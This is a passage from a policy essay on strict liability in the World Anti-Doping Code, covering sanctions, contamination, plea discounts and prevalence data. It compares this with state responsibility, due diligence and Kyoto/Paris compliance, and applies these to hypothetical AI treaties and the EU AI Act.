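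Four months would be a reasonable ban. D took almost every precaution one could expect, so her fault is near the bottom of the range. Her personal circumstances do not lower it further, because she is an experienced international swimmer with plenty of anti-doping education.

The tennis cases give a rough check on the figure. D was more careful than Cilic, because his label listed the stimulant and hers listed nothing prohibited. But he had bought glucose tablets from a pharmacy, while she had chosen a type of product with a known contamination problem and passed over a safer version. Swiatek had less reason for suspicion than D because her tablets were a regulated medicine, so D should serve longer than Swiatek's one month. Another panel could defend two months or six. Twelve would be hard to justify, because it would leave too little room for longer bans on athletes who checked nothing.

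If the steroid had been a declared ingredient of a cream that D used without reading the tube, the cream would not have been contaminated. The shortest possible ban would then have been 12 months, and a panel might well have found her fault significant and left the ban at 24 months.

### Athlete E

Athlete E drank only from sealed bottles that she opened herself, and kept them in a locked bag. While she gave an interview after a heat, a rival forced the lock and injected a steroid through the cap of one bottle. A security camera recorded it, the rival confessed, and a laboratory found the steroid in the remaining water.

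E has proved the source of the substance and shown that she could not have discovered the sabotage even with the utmost caution, so she serves no ban. She still loses her result in the race after which she was tested, and the swimmer who finished behind her moves up.

E's case would be much less certain if her coach had spiked the bottle. She could not rely on No Fault, because WADA makes her responsible for people she trusts with her drinks. She could argue that the bottle was a contaminated source because she had no reason to suspect the drink. If the panel agreed, it could give her a reprimand. If it decided that the definition excludes deliberate sabotage, it would have to ban her for at least a year. WADA's examples of contamination do not mention sabotage, so panels may have to settle the point.

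### Help with other cases

An athlete can also shorten the time she serves by helping to catch other people. Under Article 10.7.3, the organisation may suspend up to three-quarters of her ban if she gives what the Code calls Substantial Assistance. She must disclose everything she knows in a signed statement or recorded interview, and testify if asked. Her information must lead an organisation to discover facts that show a violation by someone else, or to bring a case. In exceptional circumstances, WADA can agree to suspend more than three-quarters of the ban, or to impose no ban.

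How much time she gets off her ban depends on how valuable her help is, and WADA has dropped the 2021 Code's instruction to weigh that value against the seriousness of her own violation. The organisation must set the reduction in months or years rather than as a percentage. With a percentage, a serious doper with a long ban would get more time off than a minor one with a short ban for the same information.

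From 2027, an athlete can also have up to 15% of her ban suspended for valuable information that does not implicate anyone else, such as how she used a new drug without being caught. In both cases the organisation suspends the time rather than cancelling it, so it can restore the original ban if she stops cooperating.

These rules are useful for investigators, but they help guilty athletes much more than innocent ones. Someone who organised her own doping can usually name a supplier, while an athlete who has no idea how a steroid got into her body has no information to offer.

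A panel can also cut an athlete's ban by up to half if she admits her violation before anyone knows about it and her admission is the only reliable evidence. The size of the cut depends on how likely she was to be caught anyway. The rule does not cover a confession made in the days after a test she expects to fail.

### Aggravation and repeated violations

The organisation can ask for up to two years more than the normal ban if it proves aggravating circumstances. These include using several prohibited substances, using one on several occasions, using a drug whose benefits would probably outlast the ban, taking part in a sophisticated doping scheme, and deceiving or obstructing investigators. A swimmer who faced four years for testosterone could receive six.

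An athlete avoids the increase if she proves that she did not knowingly commit the violation. The word "knowingly" may help an athlete who was reckless. Someone who ignored a clear warning about a pill counts as having acted intentionally when the starting ban is set, but she may still be able to show that she did not know she was doping.

A second violation within ten years normally brings a ban of at least six months, and the length of the first ban affects the range, as it did for athletes A to C. Suppose D and E each commit another violation a few years later that would bring a 48-month ban on its own. D faces between 52 and 96 months, because her first ban was four months. E faces 48 months, because a violation with No Fault does not count. If D's first panel had given her a reprimand and no ban, she would still face between 48 and 96 months.

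A third violation normally means a ban for life. Athletes who missed tests or who qualify for a reduction because of low fault instead face a ban of between eight years and life.

The organisation can count a violation as the athlete's second only if she committed it after receiving notice of the first, or after the organisation made reasonable efforts to notify her. This prevents one period of doping from counting as several offences because testers visited more than once. The 2027 Code adds a rule for drugs that stay in the body for a long time. If an athlete proves that a later positive test came entirely from the dose that caused her first violation, she is not at fault for the second and gets no extra ban, although she can still lose results.

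### The discount for accepting a ban early

Athlete A, who cannot explain her positive test, can still get a 25% reduction by accepting the charge within 20 days, which cuts her ban from 48 months to 36. The reduction is one year for proposed bans of more than four years, and there is none for a life ban. An athlete who gets the reduction can still have part of her ban suspended for helping investigators.

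Under the 2021 Code, athletes who settled got a year off their ban only if the proposed ban was four years or more, so those facing two years had little reason to settle. They can now settle for 18 months. Global Sports Advocates expects this change to matter most for athletes who have missed three tests. A hearing panel could still give such an athlete as little as 12 months, but she would risk getting 24.

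Athlete A can face strong pressure to accept the charge. Suppose that if she contests it, she will either find a contaminated supplement and serve four months, like D, or find nothing and serve 48. If her chance of finding one is *p*, her expected ban is 48 − 44*p* months. If she accepts the charge, she serves 36 months. The two are equal when *p* is 12/44, or about 27%. Below that, she can expect a shorter ban if she accepts, even before she pays for a lawyer and a toxicologist. If the best she can hope for from a hearing is a 24-month ban, the break-even chance of success rises to 50%.

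This calculation does not depend on whether she doped. An innocent athlete may have a better chance of finding a contaminated tub, because one exists. But if she has thrown it away or finished the tablets, her chances may be no better than those of an athlete who doped and is inventing a story. The discount therefore puts pressure on some innocent athletes to accept long bans.

There is still a good case for it. A can accept the violation without lying, unlike a defendant who pleads guilty to a crime she did not commit. Early acceptance also avoids a hearing, and Bird & Bird expect it to reduce the administrative burden. Smaller anti-doping agencies can spend the savings on testing, and rivals find out sooner who won.

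Criminal prosecutors can pressure a defendant by threatening a much more serious charge. An anti-doping organisation has less room to do this, because Article 10.2 fixes the starting ban at 48 months whether or not A wants to settle. If WADA abolished the discount and changed nothing else, A would lose an option and gain nothing. Her disadvantage is that she cannot get below four years without proof of the source or unusually strong scientific evidence.

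The fairest criticism is that an athlete may have to decide whether to accept a ban before she can find the source of the contamination. A can start testing her supplements when the organisation notifies her of the positive result, before it charges her, but contamination can take months to trace. If she accepts a 36-month ban and finds the contaminated supplement in the fourth month, she has given up the reduction that D received. WADA could let athletes reopen an accepted ban when they find strong new evidence of the source. Agencies would have to hear some of these cases again, but they would keep most of the savings because few athletes would find such evidence.

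## How the rule treats athletes who did not mean to dope

Nobody knows how many athletes like A, who test positive and cannot explain it, are innocent. A panel's decision records what an athlete could prove, which may differ from what happened. In the conference talk *Prevalence of doping use in elite sports*, de Hon (2017) said of the line between intentional and unintentional doping: "We will never know for sure". The evidence can still show roughly how often panels give athletes some benefit of the doubt.

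### Four in ten athletes received less than the standard ban

*True Dopers or Negligent Athletes?* (de Hon and van Bottenburg, 2017) gives the most direct estimate of how many violators did not mean to dope. It uses anonymous records from WADA's results database of violations in eight sports from 2010 to 2012, and treats the length of each ban as a sign of how much the panel had blamed the athlete. Four in ten athletes received a shorter ban than the standard one. Bans tended to be longer for anabolic agents, peptide hormones and hormone modulators, and for combinations of violations. The paper concludes that a large proportion of violators may have doped unintentionally.

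However, the length of a ban is an imperfect measure of intent. Some athletes with short bans knew what they were taking. They may have smoked marijuana at a party, helped investigators catch a supplier, or told the panel a convincing lie. Others received full bans because they could not find the source of a substance they did not know they had taken.

Because of these errors, the study's figure of four in ten is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the true share of unintentional violations. Let *a* be the share of athletes with reduced bans who knowingly used the substance, and *b* the share of the other athletes who did not. The true share of unintentional violations is then 0.4(1 − *a*) + 0.6*b*. If half of the athletes with reduced bans and all of the others knowingly used the substance, the share is 20%. If a tenth of the first group did so knowingly and three-tenths of the second group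 did not, it is 54%. These values are invented, but both pairs fit the study's result.

*b* is probably above zero. Ram (2012) pointed out that most athletes accused of doping are amateurs and that very few can handle the law and chemistry of their own case. An amateur weightlifter who can't pay for a toxicologist may serve a full ban for contamination that a tennis professional would have traced to its source.

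Some innocent athletes also face longer bans than they did in 2012. Rigozzi, Haas and colleagues (2015) describe the philosophy of the 2015 Code as harsher, less flexible penalties for "real cheats" than for athletes who break the rules inadvertently. That is fair if panels can tell the two groups apart. But an innocent athlete who cannot explain a steroid in her sample now faces four years, up from the two she would normally have served under the rules that de Hon and van Bottenburg studied.

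### WADA's figures do not show fault

More recent statistics do not fill the gap. WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violation (ADRV) Report* (2023) follows the 1,007 adverse findings that laboratories made in 2020 from 149,758 samples.

| What happened to the finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Violation, with a reprimand or a ban | 672 |
| No case to answer, for example because the athlete used a permitted route | 138 |
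| Closed for medical reasons, including exemptions | 113 |
| Still pending | 80 |
| Athlete cleared after disciplinary proceedings | 4 |

A quarter of the findings ended without a disciplinary case. In swimming, excluding diving and water polo, 10 of the 21 findings had a medical explanation, nine led to a violation and two were pending. But of the 676 findings that organisations pursued to a disciplinary decision, only four ended with no violation. This is to be expected under strict liability, since an athlete at that stage has few defences left.

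The 672 sanctions range from a reprimand to the longest ban, so the total doesn't show how many athletes bore little fault. Athletes who bore No Fault are even harder to find, because they committed a violation but received no ban. In its report on 2014, WADA put them in the same category as athletes whom panels had exonerated. The 2020 definition of that category mentions only exoneration.

The number of cases has grown since then. According to SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases As Testing Numbers Increased*, there were 2,301 adverse findings from 271,775 samples in 2023, and 2,005 sanctions. The sanctions may include cases that began with an investigation, so the share of findings that led to sanctions could be below 87%. Russia alone had 100 cases that began this way, most of them going back to 2011–2015. WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, said that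 the agency was making sure it could distinguish "genuine cheats" from victims of contamination, but he did not say how many athletes were in either group. The number of athletes who test positive is also uncertain, because one athlete can produce several findings, as WADA warned in notes quoted in AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*.

Athletes do still prove No Fault. The International Testing Agency announced a Colombian rider's case on 25 September 2026 in *Cyclist German Gomez Becerra receives a finding of No Fault or negligence*. The headline names him, so anyone who searches for him will find a doping violation. While preparing the 2027 Code, the World Anti-Doping Agency asked athletes about exempting No Fault cases from automatic publication. A majority thought this would balance fairness and transparency, according to the agency's guide.

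### How many supplements contain undeclared drugs

Testing supplements is another way to gauge the risk of accidental doping. Geyer and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Non-Hormonal Nutritional Supplements for Anabolic-Androgenic Steroids*, bought 634 supplements in 13 countries in 2000 and 2001. None of the labels declared a steroid, but 94 of the products (14.8%) contained one. The rate was about 21% for products from companies that also sold steroid precursors and about 10% for products from companies that did not, which is consistent with some of the contamination coming from shared production lines.

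The supplement market has changed a lot since then. Duiven and colleagues (2021), in *Undeclared Doping Substances are Highly Prevalent in Commercial Sports Nutrition Supplements*, tested 66 products from web shops and found undeclared doping substances in 25 of them, or 38%. They had picked risky products, such as those that promised more muscle, less fat or extra energy. The result is a good reason to avoid fat burners, but it is weak evidence about the magnesium tablets that D took.

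The studies establish that some supplements are contaminated, so a panel should not treat an athlete's story as far-fetched because she blames one, although it still needs a reason to believe that contamination happened in her case. The two percentages do not show that contamination more than doubled in 20 years, because the researchers chose their products differently and looked for different drugs. They also do not show what share of positive tests comes from supplements, which would depend on how many athletes take each product, how much they take, and whether a laboratory would report the resulting trace.

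### Deterrence is hard to measure

Supporters of strict liability could accept that it hurts some innocent athletes but argue that it prevents much more doping. In the 2027 Code, WADA describes deterrence as diverting "potential dopers" through robust rules and sanctions that everyone knows about. The Code relies on education to prevent unintentional violations as well as intentional ones. An athlete who reads labels because she fears a ban can still take a banned ingredient that the label omits.

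Whether the threat works is unclear. In 2017, de Hon concluded that "effectiveness cannot be identified" for the time being, although he thought the tools for studying anti-doping policy were readily available.

One such tool is the randomised-response survey, which lets athletes admit to doping without exposing themselves. Each athlete privately thinks of someone's birthday, and the date determines whether she answers a harmless question or one asking if she has knowingly doped in the past year. The researchers see only a yes or a no, so they cannot tell which question she answered, but they know the odds of getting each one. Suppose two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and half of the rest will say yes to the harmless one. If 40% of all answers are yes, the harmless question accounts for about 17 percentage points. The other 23 points come from the two-thirds who got the doping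 question, so about 35% of athletes have doped.

Ulrich and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, used this method with 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships in Daegu and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha had doped in the previous year. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the drug tests at those events, respectively, were positive.

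*Hidden Figures* (Petróczi et al., 2022) used a different indirect method at the same events and got estimates less than half as high as Ulrich's. The true figure could therefore be much lower, but it would still be far above the share of positive tests. Worldwide, that share was 0.80% in 2023 and 0.78% in 2024, according to *WADA* (Magyar Hírlap, 2025), a Hungarian press report that calls the results positive in its headline but "atypical" in its text.

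Much of the gap arises because surveys and tests measure different things. The survey covers a whole year, while a urine test covers only the period in which the drug is detectable. If 20% of athletes used a drug that was detectable for nine weeks of the year, tests on random days would catch about 3.5% of all athletes. Athletes who stopped doping early enough to test clean would lower the figure further. The survey also measures knowing use, whereas positive tests include people like D and E.

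The share of positive tests also depends heavily on which athletes the testers choose. In 2020, laboratories reported findings in 69 of 347 bodybuilding samples, about 20%, but in 67 of 22,124 football samples, about 0.3%. If an agency tests more bodybuilders and fewer footballers, its positive rate will rise even if nobody changes their behaviour.

Neither measure isolates the effect of strict liability. A laboratory finds the same testosterone in the swimmer's urine whether or not her intent matters under the rules, so the liability rule can affect the results only by changing what athletes do. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar sports with different liability rules but the same testing and bans. The Code makes this almost impossible by giving every sport the same rule.

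Strict liability probably does little more to deter athletes who dope knowingly. A rule that presumed fault but let them rebut the presumption would punish them just as severely unless they deceived the panel. Strict liability may do more to change the behaviour of careless athletes, who lose their results however good their excuse is. But even good evidence that testing and long bans reduce doping would not show that a panel needs to ignore an athlete's innocence when deciding whether a violation occurred.

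### How courts have limited the penalties

Courts and arbitrators have asked whether a particular rule or penalty goes further than it has to, and they have not needed to know how many innocent athletes strict liability catches to decide that.

In *Puerta v ITF* (2006), a CAS panel refused to impose the minimum ban in the Code. Mariano Puerta, an Argentine tennis player, had already served a nine-month ban for clenbuterol, which he had taken for asthma. After he lost the French Open final in 2005, he tested positive for a tiny amount of etilefrine, a stimulant. The panel accepted that he had drunk from a glass his wife had used for her medicine, and found that his fault was not significant. Under the 2003 Code, a second violation meant a life ban, which the panel could reduce to no less than eight years. The panel considered eight years out of all proportion to his fault. It treated this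 as a gap in the Code, applied the principle of proportionality to fill it, and banned him for two years.

The 2027 Code would make that step unnecessary in a similar case. If drinking from the glass of water would have led to a six-month ban on its own, the panel would choose a ban for the second violation between 12 months (twice six months) and 15 months (the first ban plus six months).

Puerta's case is less helpful to an athlete who can't explain her positive test. The panel could call eight years disproportionate because it had accepted his account and knew how small his mistake was. It also said its solution was for very rare cases, and it left his disqualification in place.

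A court outside sport, the European Court of Justice, considered the rules in *Meca-Medina* (2006). The long-distance swimmers David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen had tested positive for nandrolone in 1999. Their federation banned them for four years, and CAS cut the bans to two years after experiments suggested that eating boar meat could also cause a positive test. The swimmers complained to the European Commission that the limit for nandrolone, two billionths of a gram per millilitre of urine, was too low and broke competition law.

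The swimmers lost, but the court rejected the argument that anti-doping rules fall outside European law just because they concern sport. It held that such rules could restrict competition by wrongly excluding athletes, and that the restrictions must not go beyond what is necessary for fair sport. A rule could fail this test if it set the limit for a substance too low or made the penalties too severe. The swimmers had not shown that the nandrolone limit was too low and had not argued that their bans were excessive. Athletes can therefore use the judgment to challenge a penalty, but the court did not endorse a four-year ban for someone who cannot find the source of the substance.

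WADA has also sought advice on human rights. Jean-Paul Costa, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights, reviewed a draft of the 2015 Code in 2013 and concluded that its longer bans were compatible with human rights. Michael Beloff, an English barrister, gave an opinion during the latest revision. According to WADA's guide, he suggested listing the permitted purposes of laboratory analysis in one place, and the drafters did so. WADA took the legal risk seriously enough to seek these opinions, but they carry less weight than a judgment in a contested case, where the athlete's lawyer could have challenged the reasoning.

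### What changes to the rule would cost

In its guide, the World Anti-Doping Agency concedes that "no perfect solution has been found" for contamination. It accepts that panels have handled the problem inconsistently, as they did with Moore and Knighton, but replies that many athletes who did dope also blame contamination. WADA does not say how many of these claims are false, and the case for most reforms depends on that number.

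#### More reporting limits

Minimum reporting levels protect innocent athletes best, because laboratories do not report traces below them and so no case begins. A scientific and legal panel has worked for almost a decade on levels for known contaminants, and WADA recently added a working group on contamination. WADA's approach to clenbuterol, which some farmers give to livestock, combines a reporting level with an investigation.

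The drawback of a higher reporting level is that testers have less time to catch a doper. Suppose the amount of a drug in an athlete's urine halves every day and starts at 1,000 times the reporting level. She will test positive for about ten days. If WADA raises the level tenfold, she will test positive for less than seven, so a test on a random day is a third less likely to catch her. For a drug that leaves the body more slowly, the period would shrink by more days.

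That drawback may be acceptable for a drug that is common in meat and that few athletes use on purpose. Raising the level for every steroid makes much less sense, because dopers could plan their doping to stay below it.

#### A lighter burden on the source

WADA could let an athlete disprove intent with a plausible explanation, even if she couldn't show where the drug came from. Suppose, for illustration, that among athletes who would otherwise serve four years, this helped 40% of the innocent ones and 20% of the dopers. If 20 of every 100 such athletes are innocent, the change would help eight innocent athletes and 16 dopers. If 50 are innocent, it would help 20 innocent athletes and 10 dopers. The real share of innocent athletes is unknown. People can reasonably disagree about the change depending on whether they think almost all unexplained steroid cases are deliberate doping or half are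 accidents.

#### Shorter bans for traces

A shorter ban for any trace would be simple to apply and would spare athletes an expensive search. Unlike a reporting limit, it would leave the violation and the disqualification in place. But it would also shorten the ban of a doper tested at the end of a course of steroids, when only a trace was left. The new exception for athletes with scientific evidence avoids this by requiring them to rule out intentional use, though few will have the samples to do it. A reasonable compromise would be to shorten the ban for a trace only when the drug is a known contaminant and other evidence makes a recent full dose unlikely, without requiring the higher standard of proof.

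#### Less damage before the hearing

Some protections let few dopers escape. From 2027, an organisation that has imposed a mandatory provisional suspension may lift it if the drug probably came from a contaminated source or the athlete probably bore No Fault. It may also lift the suspension if it would otherwise last longer than the ban the organisation is seeking. If the organisation refuses, the athlete can appeal to CAS. An athlete who is likely to receive only a reprimand should not have to miss a world championship while her case is pending.

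Agencies could also pay for laboratory tests of supplements when an athlete cannot afford them. This would help the amateurs whom Ram describes. It would do little for dopers, because testing a clean supplement would give them no excuse. A doper could add a steroid to her own tub, so the laboratory would need to test an unopened tub from the same batch, as it did for D.

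## How treaties and AI laws now treat intent and diligence

A country that breaks a treaty by accident has usually still broken it. Similarly, under Article 2.1 of the World Anti-Doping Code, a steroid in an athlete's sample is enough for a violation. But governments can agree on a different rule in any treaty, and they often do. Many treaty obligations require only that a government take enough care, and a government that does so has complied even if the harm happens anyway.

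### A breach normally needs no intent

The general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts statements of international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. The International Court of Justice did so again in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

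Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The state need not have intended the breach, and the breach need not have harmed anyone. If a treaty requires each party to pass a certain law by June and one parliament runs out of time, that country is in breach in July, even if no other country has lost anything.

The Commission left the mental element to each treaty and adopted no presumption for any one standard, so liability is not always strict. Under the Genocide Convention, for example, killing members of a group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Other treaties make a breach depend on what officials knew or how careful they were. If a treaty contains no such requirement, a court looks only at what the state did.

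The shooting federation lost its case against Quigley because its definition of doping required intent. If a treaty forbade governments to "seek" a dangerous AI capability, a government whose developer had found one by accident could use the same defence.

A state that breaks a treaty by accident can sometimes plead *force majeure*, meaning that an event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. A storm that blows a military aircraft into another country's airspace is a standard example. The defence fails if complying only became harder, or if the state had accepted the risk of the event. Suppose a treaty forbids any AI model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and a company trains one without expecting it to be so capable. The company's government would struggle to plead *force majeure*, because it could have complied by preventing the training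 run.

A government accused of breaching an AI treaty also could not defend itself by showing that the model was legal at home or that its regulator had approved it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected a similar defense in 1923. Germany had refused to let the steamship Wimbledon through the Kiel Canal, arguing that letting it pass would have violated German neutrality orders. The court held that a national order could not override the Treaty of Versailles, which opened the canal.

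### Promising a result and promising to try

International lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to bring about the required result. It breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use its available means to pursue the objective, so a state that does all it can has complied even if it doesn't achieve the objective.

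The climate treaties contain both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. As the United Nations court explained, the 1992 framework convention on climate change requires every party to compile and publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions. This is an obligation of result, so a country that publishes no inventory is in breach. The duty to cooperate in developing cleaner technology is an obligation of conduct, so a country that cooperates in good faith has complied even if the technology never works.

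The court warned that the distinction is not always strict. Developed countries must adopt policies that limit their emissions, which the court treated as an obligation of result. But the policy must be able to achieve the goal, so a judge has to assess its quality as well as confirm that it exists.

The choice matters most when a government has been careful but unlucky. In the network-hacking example, suppose the company tested its model before release and the model scored below the threshold, but eight months later an outside team with better tools gets it to score above. The government is in breach if the treaty obliges each party to ensure that no such model exists on its territory. If parties must only do their best to prevent such models, the score alone doesn't establish a breach, and other governments have to examine what this one did beforehand.

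### What counts as due diligence

Due diligence is the care that an obligation of conduct demands. The International Court of Justice discussed it at length because the court considers preventing significant environmental harm to be states' most important customary duty on climate change. A state breaches that duty if it fails to take the measures in its power to prevent the harm, but harm to the climate is not by itself a breach.

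To meet this standard, a government must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. The rules must cover private companies as well as public bodies. The government must take more care when the harm is more likely and more serious.

A government must also look for the relevant science, so it cannot protect itself by avoiding studies that might reveal a danger. The court accepted, however, that a country without the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault. The standard can rise as knowledge improves. A government must use readily available technology, taking into account its cost and the country's means, and even non-binding international standards can affect what others may expect of it.

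A doping panel also weighs risk and care, but only to set the athlete's ban, whereas a state that lacks money or expertise may not have committed a breach at all. The court added that the standard rises as a country becomes richer and more capable, and that limited means do not excuse undue delay.

In a treaty, diligence also includes the government's diligence, which may differ from the developer's. Suppose two countries promise to take due care to prevent the network-hacking capability. Country A licenses large training runs, requires tests during and after training, and sends inspectors. Country B relies on companies' assurances. A company in each country then trains a model that crosses the threshold.

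The treaty required each government to supervise its developer, so a developer's good record does not by itself show that the government complied. State A may have complied even if its developer hid test results from the inspectors, and state B may be in breach even if its developer ran every sensible test.

Proving a lack of care can be difficult when the evidence is inside the accused state. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and Britain could not prove who had laid them. Because Albania had exclusive control of the area, the court allowed Britain to rely on inferences. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn passing ships. A state that suspected another of tolerating a secret training run would need similar help, since it would not have access to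 the data centre, its records or its staff.

Drafters can make some breaches easier to prove by adding procedural duties. In environmental law, a state may have to notify and consult its neighbours, and it can be held responsible for not doing so even if it took reasonable measures to prevent the harm itself. It is much easier to establish whether a government sent a notice than whether it supervised a company well enough.

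### When a private developer's act becomes the state's breach

Most of the companies that train the most capable AI models are private, and a state is not normally responsible for what private parties do, but it is responsible for the acts of its own organs. These include ministries, courts, the armed forces and local authorities, down to junior officials acting in their official capacity. If a defence ministry's laboratory trained a forbidden model, the training would count as the state's own act, even if the laboratory's head had disobeyed an order not to train it, provided she was acting in her official capacity.

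Private conduct also counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom the United States had funded and supported. The court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for the abuses they committed, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which those abuses occurred. In the *Tadić* case (1999), the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but it was deciding whether a conflict was international, not whether a state was responsible.

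Under the demanding test, a developer's training run would not count as an act of the state just because the government gave the developer subsidies, chips and contracts. State ownership would not be enough either, because international law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company is exercising public powers or the state uses its control to bring about the particular result. A state that told its national AI company to train a forbidden model would therefore be responsible for the training, but a state that only held 60% of the company's shares might not be.

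The state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. When militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was not at first an act of Iran, but Iran breached its duty to protect the embassy because its authorities took no effective action. The International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to companies that emit greenhouse gases. A state that fails to regulate them with due diligence is responsible for that failure, even if the companies' emissions are not attributable to it.

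The wording of the main obligation therefore affects whom it covers and how strict it is. "No party shall develop such a model" may leave a private company's training run outside the prohibition unless the state was behind it. "Each party shall ensure that nobody develops such a model on its territory" covers the company directly, but parties may then argue about whether "ensure" requires a result or only due diligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by having each party promise never to develop chemical weapons and, in a separate provision, to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing so.

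### Fault has little effect on the remedy

Under the general law, a state that has committed a wrongful act must keep performing the obligation, end the breach if it is continuing and, in appropriate circumstances, guarantee that it will not happen again. These consequences are not graded by fault, as a doping ban is. Ending the breach might mean withdrawing the network-hacking model from use or deleting it, even if the developer had been careful.

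If the breach caused damage, the state must repair it in full. The claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the loss. Compensation depends on the size of the loss, so a state normally owes the same amount for $10 million of damage whether the breach was accidental or deliberate. It may owe nothing for a deliberate breach that causes no damage.

Other countries may be able to complain about a breach without having suffered any loss. The International Court of Justice held that all parties to the climate treaties have a legal interest in the treaties' main obligations on emissions, so any party can demand that another stop a breach. But a party that has not been injured cannot claim compensation for itself. A swimmer who finishes second to a doped rival has less standing, since she cannot appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

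A treaty can replace these default rules with its own penalties, as the Kyoto Protocol did for countries that exceeded their emissions limits.

### Kyoto counted tonnes and Paris asks for effort

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for 37 countries and the European Union. Between 2008 and 2012, they had to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. Each received an emissions allowance and could buy more from countries with some to spare. The International Court of Justice has said that a country that missed its target may have committed a wrongful act, and that a court could still find this today, even without newer targets.

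The enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee applied a fixed penalty. A country lost 1.3 tonnes from its next period's allowance for each tonne it emitted over its current one. If a country with an allowance of 500 million tonnes emitted 510 million and bought nothing to cover the difference, its next allowance would shrink by 13 million tonnes. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell allowances.

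A country lost 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for each tonne of excess emissions, whether the cause was a cold winter, a failed policy or deliberate indifference. The first tonne repays the excess, and the other 0.3 works like interest. For a country that repaid five years later, the rate would be about 5.4% a year. That is enough to discourage a government from choosing to borrow from the next period, but it isn't a severe punishment for an accident.

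Kyoto's rule made it easy to establish what each country owed, but the penalty depended on there being a next period and on the country staying in the protocol. Governments adopted targets for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment containing them did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended, and they have set no Kyoto targets since. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew from the protocol with effect from December 2012, before the final accounts for the first period were due.

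Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must prepare and submit a national target for greenhouse gas emissions every five years, and a country that submits nothing is in breach. Reaching the target is an obligation of conduct, so a government that makes its best efforts and falls short has complied.

The court held that each government must exercise due diligence to ensure that its target represents its highest possible ambition, so governments are not completely free to choose easy targets. But a judge could decide whether a government had emitted 510 million tonnes much more easily than whether it could have been more ambitious. The agreement's compliance committee is meant to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and does not make findings of responsibility, although a country could still take a dispute to a court that has jurisdiction.

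Under Kyoto, governments could see from years of emissions data that they were heading for a breach, and they could buy allowances to avoid it. An AI developer may learn that a model has crossed a capability threshold only after training it, and it cannot buy unused capability from another country to offset the breach. Kyoto is therefore good evidence that states will accept penalties that ignore fault for breaches they can monitor and correct, but weaker evidence that they would accept them for unexpected ones.

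### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Fixed penalties make more sense if most breaches are deliberate, but Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most treaty breaches are not. They thought governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because negotiating the terms would otherwise have been wasted effort.

Chayes and Chayes gave three main explanations for breaches. The treaty may be ambiguous, so each side honestly believes it has complied. A government may lack the money, expertise or administrative control to do what it promised. Or it may need time to change conditions at home, and other countries may judge it before the changes take effect. They thought reporting, technical help and procedures for settling disputes would address these problems better than sanctions, which are costly to impose and which governments rarely use.

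All three explanations can matter under a duty of due diligence, particularly a lack of capacity, which the court's climate opinion treats as relevant to whether there was a breach. They matter much less under an obligation of result, where a country that could not afford inspectors would be in breach, as would one that had bribed them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that even if compliance was generally high, governments might be complying because many treaties required little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires more gives each party a greater temptation to cheat, so Downs and his coauthors expected it to need stronger enforcement.

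Russia easily met its target under the Kyoto Protocol because its emissions had collapsed with its economy in the 1990s. Its compliance is almost no evidence of how it would have behaved if the target had required expensive cuts. Similarly, a record of innocent breaches of undemanding treaties is poor evidence that breaches of a demanding one would be innocent.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Chayes and Chayes explain why many existing breaches happen, while Downs and his co-authors warn against assuming that breaches of more demanding treaties will happen for the same reasons. A ban on an AI capability with great military or commercial value would be demanding in Downs's sense. Some governments might break it deliberately and others because they could not supervise their companies, and either kind of breach could produce the same test score.

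### What AI laws penalise

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal consequences to the amount of computation used to train a model, but considers fault before imposing a fine. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category. Its provider must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception.

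Crossing the threshold is legal, but the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. A provider that broke the rules despite taking proper care should therefore not be fined.

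The Act uses a threshold of computing power to decide who has to be careful, whereas a laboratory finding under the Code establishes that an athlete has committed a violation. The threshold also gives more warning, because a developer chooses how much computing power to use and can estimate the total before training starts. It can go over 10^25 operations by accident only if it miscounts, changes its plans carelessly or misunderstands what counts. It has much less control over what the model will be able to do. The draft agreement that the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025 also limits the computing power used in training, so many accidental breaches of its limits would be similarly easier to avoid.

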